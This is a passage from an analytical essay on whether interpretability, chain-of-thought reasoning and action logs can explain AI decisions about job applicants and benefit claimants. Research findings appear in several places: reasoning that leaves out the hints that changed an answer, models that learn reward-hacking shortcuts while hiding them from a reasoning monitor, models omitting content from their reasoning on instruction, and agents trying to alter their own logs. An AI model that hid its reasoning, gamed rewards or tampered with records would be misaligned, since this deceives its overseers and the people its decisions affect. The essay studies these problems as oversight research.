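Mahale tested the explanations in two ways. Sufficiency ($S$) measures how far the cited heads account for the answer on their own, and comprehensiveness ($C$) measures how much the model's preference for "Mary" weakens without them. The cited heads scored 100% for sufficiency but only 22% for comprehensiveness, because other parts of the model could do the same work. Combining the two gives

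$$F_1=\frac{2SC}{S+C}=\frac{2\times1\times0.22}{1+0.22}\approx0.36$$

Six heads chosen at random scored 35.6%, almost the same as the 36.0% for Mahale's heads. Removing the random heads weakened the preference for "Mary" slightly more than removing Mahale's did. The sufficiency score is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the six heads Mahale identified account for 61.4% of the model's preference.

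The sentences the language model wrote scored 99% for quality, but the score measured only whether they included items such as the names of the heads and the attention percentages. No one asked people whether the explanations helped them. The paper acknowledges this and warns that its explanations could make users overconfident.

The paper therefore doesn't support the claim that the tool can explain a high-risk decision. In the loan example on the code page, the user enters an applicant's income and missed payments and supplies "Denied" as the correct answer. The output includes a list of attention heads and a grade from A to F. A rejected applicant could not learn from the list whether her income or her missed payments counted against her. A sample setting for the tool's automatic check rejects explanations that score below 0.40, so it would reject the average explanation in the paper.

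Point 2(d) of Annex IV concerns training data, although the website also says it requires companies to document a model's internal reasoning. Point 2(b) requires a description of the system's "general logic", which a provider could write without tracing a circuit. Glassbox discloses that its documents are not legal advice and don't guarantee compliance, and it tells users to consult a lawyer. The strongest evidence against relying on these documents is Mahale's own later experiment, in which circuits for the same kind of sentence led to contradictory statements.

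### Hiring bias and hidden goals

Interpretability has been more useful for finding faults in a model than for explaining a single decision. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested how language models choose job candidates by giving commercial and open models CVs that differed in signs of race and gender. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview recommendation rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The models favored Black over White candidates and women over men, and prompts telling them not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this.

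Karvonen and Marks then found patterns of activity inside the open models that tracked race and gender, and neutralized those patterns while the models ran. This usually reduced the difference to below 1% and always to below 2.5%, with little effect on the models' other abilities. The method didn't require an attribution graph or an explanation of any single rejection.

An employer could use this experiment to make its hiring tool fairer, and a regulator could ask why it had not. Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing outcomes, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model, but they needed the models' internals to correct it. An employer that rents a closed model could repeat the comparison but would have to ask the model's maker to correct any bias it found.

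Results may also differ between settings. *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanation methods that includes CV screening, found that closed models responded much less to demographic details, probably because their makers had trained them to. It also found that methods for explaining a model's output through concepts such as a candidate's gender could be much better.

Anthropic has tested whether auditors can find a fault in a model without being told what it is. Its researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. One such error was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model. Three discovered the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals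 or its training data, did not discover it.

Since the successful teams combined several methods, the exercise doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Lindsey and colleagues looked more closely at a model trained in this way. Features related to the errors were active in every conversation they studied, even those on unrelated subjects. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "chocolate", but when the researchers suppressed those features, it answered "vegetables". Both results are encouraging, but the researchers had planted the fault themselves and could check what the teams found. An auditor of a commercial model would not know whether it had a fault.

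### Amodei's target and the needs of regulators

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei compared the field's goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model. He expected such a scan within five to ten years, but worried that this might be too late, because AI systems as capable as a country full of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He set a goal for Anthropic that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

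As of December 2026, there is little sign that Anthropic will meet its goal on time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes models whose workings researchers neither understand nor reliably control. In its October review, METR relied mainly on the limits of the models' abilities. If Anthropic could reliably detect most problems by looking inside the models, METR could have relied on that instead.

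Amodei also wrote that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in areas such as mortgages, where lenders must explain their decisions, and he hoped Anthropic could gain a commercial advantage by removing this obstacle. Simple models of the kind Rudin recommends suit ordinary credit data, so the obstacle mainly affects lenders that want a language model to make the decision.

Defenders of the existing laws can reply that individual rights never required anyone to trace a computation. The CJEU rejected giving CK an algorithm or a description of every step, and Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision. Similarly, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, will depend more on records of their inputs, actions, approvals and results than on their written reasoning. It describes a full mechanistic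 account of such tasks as far beyond current capabilities.

This reply is right that the applicant should receive the letter. Learning that a different job title would have raised his score to 84 is more useful to him than a graph. But someone still has to check that the letter is true, and rerunning the tool tests only the changes that someone thinks to try. A tester who doesn't think to remove the childcare gap won't learn that it mattered. Lindsey and colleagues argue that tracing is valuable mainly because it can suggest explanations that researchers would not have guessed, which they can then test by simpler means.

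Regulators are better placed than applicants to use the method this way. They can spend weeks on one model that scores millions of people, hire specialists and keep trade secrets confidential. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code, if the developer's documents don't provide enough information.

In 2025, Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models because it wasn't clear what such a law should require. He preferred making companies disclose how they use interpretability when they test models before release. Mahale's results support that caution, since a company required to file a circuit could choose the settings that produced the most reassuring one.

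A regulator can do more with a fault it finds than with a clean result. If inspectors found that features for gender were lowering women's scores, they could suppress the features, compare the scores of men and women, and build a case on that comparison without asking a court to trust the graph. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations, so finding no such features would be only weak evidence that a model was safe. An employer that offered that result as proof of fair hiring would still have to show how its tool scored men and women.

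## A model's written reasoning as an explanation of its decision

Tracing one score can take an expert hours, but many language models write something that looks like an explanation every time they answer. Before giving the answer, the model produces a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem step by step. If the CV-ranking tool runs on such a model, its file on the rejected applicant might already contain this passage:

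> The candidate has a solid logistics background, but the job needs three years of delivery planning. The candidate was a dispatch coordinator, which is related but narrower. The match is moderate, with a score of 61.

The employer could paste this into its letter with almost no effort. The passage is about this particular man, and he can understand and dispute it. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether such passages are true.

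### How the text can affect the answer

The chain of thought is part of the model's input when the tool produces the score, so it can influence the score. An explanation that the employer requests afterwards comes too late to do that. Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59 also came after the answer. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful, but its position before the answer doesn't guarantee that.

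The probability that the tool gives a particular score is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

where $x$ is the CV and instructions, $r$ is a possible chain of thought and $y$ is the score. Suppose the man's two-year childcare gap lowers his score. It could do so through $P(y\mid x,r)$, because the model still has the CV in front of it when it writes the score and can respond to something that the reasoning left out. Or it could do so through $P(r\mid x)$, by making the model more likely to write an unfavorable account of his job title. In that case the written reasoning really did help to produce the score, but it leaves out what led the model to write it.

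The employer may not have the full reasoning either. Providers of frontier models often show customers only a summary, which can introduce errors.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can't directly check what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a few worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Across 13 tasks, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

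The model's reasoning changed to support the biased answer. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model wrote that the phrase refers to soccer's 18-yard box. With the bias, it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf, and judged the sentence implausible. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

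Those models wrote reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Later developers trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought by default and get better answers by doing so. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question twice, once with a hint and once without, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. The basic measure is

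$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning mentions using the hint}}{\text{all answers that changed to match the hint}}$$

with an adjustment for answers that would have changed by chance. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion. Others were more troubling, such as a message that gave the answer and said someone had obtained it through unauthorized access.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it left out the hint and 1,439 when it mentioned it, so an applicant can't assume that a detailed explanation is faithful.

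In these cases, the models left out a hint that had changed their answer. People also leave things out when they explain themselves, and they aren't expected to list every cause, but a lender that left out a factor this important would probably break the US rule on stating the principal reasons for a refusal. The same problem occurs in hiring without an artificial hint. Karvonen and Marks found that models recommended candidates differently by race and gender, with no sign of this in their written reasoning.

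The hint experiments are limited because a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. Later in 2025, METR found that when hints were so complicated that models needed written steps to use them, those steps almost always appeared in the text. Written reasoning is therefore most trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues still considered it unclear in *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they show users.

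### How much models can do without writing

Recent models need to write out their reasoning for fewer problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how easily an overseer can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. It finds that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

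AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working, using the estimated time a strong competition student would need as the measure of difficulty. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model in the tests.

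A model that can solve, without writing out its reasoning, competition mathematics problems that take people 40 minutes probably doesn't need a chain of thought to score a CV. A recruiter may spend only a few minutes on a CV, and comparing it with a job advertisement involves few steps that depend on one another. This comparison is rough, because time spent on mathematics problems doesn't translate exactly to decisions about people. If the model doesn't need a chain of thought, METR's reassuring result would not apply, and the passage about delivery planning may have played no part in the score.

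OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing it down when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Better prediction is one of the main reasons developers build larger models. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, although they call their two measures imperfect proxies.

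The second of those measures was how well a model can control what its reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at this, which it considered good news because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. AISI's December tests were less reassuring. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. An assessment of a CV might take only a hundred words, so an employer could instruct its tool never to mention career gaps and might get reasoning that omits them whether or not they affected the scores.

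AISI gave these instructions explicitly, and 凤凰网 notes that the report has no data on how often models omit things in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which asked developers to report such changes. That paper described written reasoning as a useful but fragile opportunity for oversight.

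### What happens when training penalizes the text

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good. The best recent figures come from a training run at Google. During training, models sometimes learn to take shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. In this small run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what followed, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

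| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise in the second row. It would have mentioned 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the fall.

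An earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), applied similar pressure. The researchers had one model read another's reasoning to detect shortcuts. This worked much better than looking only at actions and outputs, even when the monitoring model was the weaker of the two. They then trained the monitored model to avoid being flagged. It behaved better under light pressure, but under heavy pressure it kept taking shortcuts and stopped revealing them in its reasoning.

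This effect can occur even when training doesn't target the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common penalty that keeps a model's writing close to how it wrote before the training. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The original model would have described honest attempts, so the penalty preserved that description after the behavior had changed.

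Training can also push in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which one can write as

$$I(R;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,R)$$

$H(Y\mid X)$ is a reader's uncertainty about the output $Y$ after seeing only the input $X$, and $H(Y\mid X,R)$ is her uncertainty after also reading the reasoning $R$. If a reader who has seen only the CV thinks the tool is equally likely to shortlist the man or not, her uncertainty is one bit. If the reasoning then makes her 90% sure of the result, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits.

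No monitor judges the text, so training doesn't reward the model for making it look innocent. The method worked on three models whose reasoning had become less informative because of other training. It also helped readers predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been affected in this way.

The applicant, though, needs to know what caused his score more than whether the reasoning predicts it. The passage about delivery planning ends with the score, so a reader can predict the output from it with certainty, even if the childcare gap was the real cause. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports that the training made the final answer depend more on the reasoning, which is closer to what he needs. But he still wouldn't know why the model had written an unfavorable account of his job.

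### Sending the reasoning to the applicant

If the employer copies the model's passage into its letter, the man receives fluent, relevant text that he can contest. The text may well look like a "clear and meaningful" explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. But he could spend a week collecting proof that dispatch coordinators plan deliveries, and be turned down again because of the gap.

Other laws are stricter on paper. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and US lenders have to give the factors they actually considered or scored. A false explanation would breach both rules, but a judge who reads only the letter has nothing to check the explanation against. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" aroused suspicion because it didn't fit the refusal, and a language model is much better at writing reasons that fit the decision.

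The duty to give reasons also creates the kind of pressure that Google's training run applied. Suppose the vendor's lawyers find that its tool sometimes writes "the career break raises concerns about commitment". The vendor could look for the bias and remove it from the scores, but it would be cheaper to penalize the sentence in training or instruct the tool not to write it. The experiments suggest that the tool might then keep treating parents the same way without saying so. An employer that wants to know how its tool behaves should therefore leave the internal reasoning unaltered and write the applicant's letter separately.

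Google and OpenAI studied shortcuts in training, so their percentages don't apply to decisions about job applicants. But whatever the subject, if training rewards both a result and an acceptable text about it, a model can learn to produce both without making the text match the result.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Researchers who work on monitoring reply that imperfect reasoning is far better than none. *Monitoring Monitorability* tested frontier models in three ways: by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning reflected the change, by checking whether the text showed how the model reached its answer, and by using the text to predict properties of the output. The models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning usually revealed more. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude wrote more when it didn't mention a hint it had used. More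 time to think gives a monitor more text to read, but on a particular question a model may need extra words to justify an answer it took from a hint.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Real incidents give this some support. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stayed transparent even when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records, and that METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

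These researchers want to know whether a model's written reasoning will expose serious misbehavior somewhere in thousands of runs. The applicant is concerned with one decision, so what the reasoning leaves out matters more to him. If his file contains the sentence about commitment, he has strong evidence for a discrimination claim, and a court should let him see it. If the file doesn't mention the gap, the employer can't infer much from the omission.

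Suppose there is a 20% chance that the gap decided his score, and that the tool mentions a decisive factor 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints. If the tool never blames the gap wrongly, the chance that it was decisive despite going unmentioned is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.75}{0.2\times0.75+0.8\times1}\approx0.16$$

The employer's clean record lowers the suspicion from 20% to 16%. A newer model's written reasoning might include more or less than a quarter of decisive factors, so the employer would have to test its own tool to find out.

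Such evidence is also available only if somebody keeps it. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't make systems harder to scrutinize in order to make them more capable. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but this helps the man only if the tool's logs include its reasoning, which the Act doesn't clearly require.

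### When a person adopts the model's reasons

An employer might answer that it doesn't matter who drafted the reasons if a person checked and took responsibility for them. Judges sign opinions their clerks drafted, and officials sign letters their colleagues wrote.

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a version of this argument in its 2024 judgment T-323. A judge in Cartagena had ruled that a health insurer couldn't charge fees for an autistic child's therapy, and copied ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions into his ruling. The Constitutional Court held that he had not violated the right to due process, because he had reached his decision and given reasons for it before he consulted the chatbot. It also held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use it should disclose this and verify its output.

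The order of events was decisive in that case because the judge had reached the decision without ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's text couldn't misreport what had produced it. The ruling gives little support to an official who reads a model's recommendation first and then signs the reasons that came with it.

The woman refused housing benefit could accept reasons that the caseworker adopts from the model if the caseworker checks them against the legal conditions for the benefit. The refusal would then rest on those conditions, even if the model had originally flagged her because of her postcode. A caseworker who checks only that the letter reads well has confirmed nothing about the facts.

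Hiring is harder, since no law determines which candidate deserves an interview. A recruiter can confirm that the man was a dispatch coordinator and that the job requires delivery planning, but this doesn't show that either fact lowered his score. To adopt the reasons honestly, she would have to read the CV without the tool's assessment and decide whether she would have rejected him on those grounds. Doing this for the 280 applicants whose CVs nobody opened would take about 23 hours at five minutes each, and would remove most of the reason for buying the tool.

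Alternatively, the employer can present the reasons as the tool's and test them by rerunning the tool on altered CVs. The model's passage can suggest what to test first, but the employer should also test factors that the passage doesn't mention, above all any whose influence would embarrass the employer.

### Action logs for agents

An agent might fetch records, run a calculation, send a message and ask an official to approve the result. Ordinary software can log each of these steps as it happens, so the log, unlike written reasoning, doesn't rely on the model's description of what it did.

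Suppose the city uses an agent to process the woman's application. Her log might contain four entries:

| Log entry | What she can check | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fetched a household record dated January | Her brother moved out in March | Whether the agent saw a later record elsewhere |
| Agent ran the benefit calculator with two incomes | The calculator should have used one | Nothing important, since the rules are public |
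| Language model rated the file "high risk" | A model made this judgment | Why it did |
| Caseworker approved the refusal after nine seconds | The approval was very quick | Whether the caseworker had already read the file |

The first two entries would probably win her appeal, and neither required insight into the model. They also point to an error that the model's written reasoning might have confidently repeated, because a model given an outdated record will reason from it.

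The third entry has the same problem as the man's score of 61, because a log can record the model's inputs and outputs but not what connected them. To find that out, someone would still have to rerun the model with altered inputs. OpenAI's results on monitoring suggest that the city should also keep the written reasoning, because investigators who see only actions miss things. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise defines monitorability by what people can tell from actions, outputs and any other available evidence.

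*Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists approval fatigue and automation bias among the main problems of systems that keep a human in the loop. An official who clicks "approve" three hundred times a day may barely review each request, but the log will still show that a human approved them all. Recording how long each review took and how often the official disagreed would make the log more informative. The city should also store the log where the agent can't change it, since OpenAI's agents tried to alter theirs.

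The city could avoid the third entry by using the agent only to collect the documents and draft the letter, and having the benefit calculator decide the case. A clerk could then check the refusal against the published rules. The model's reasoning would matter only if someone needed to find out why it had fetched the wrong record.
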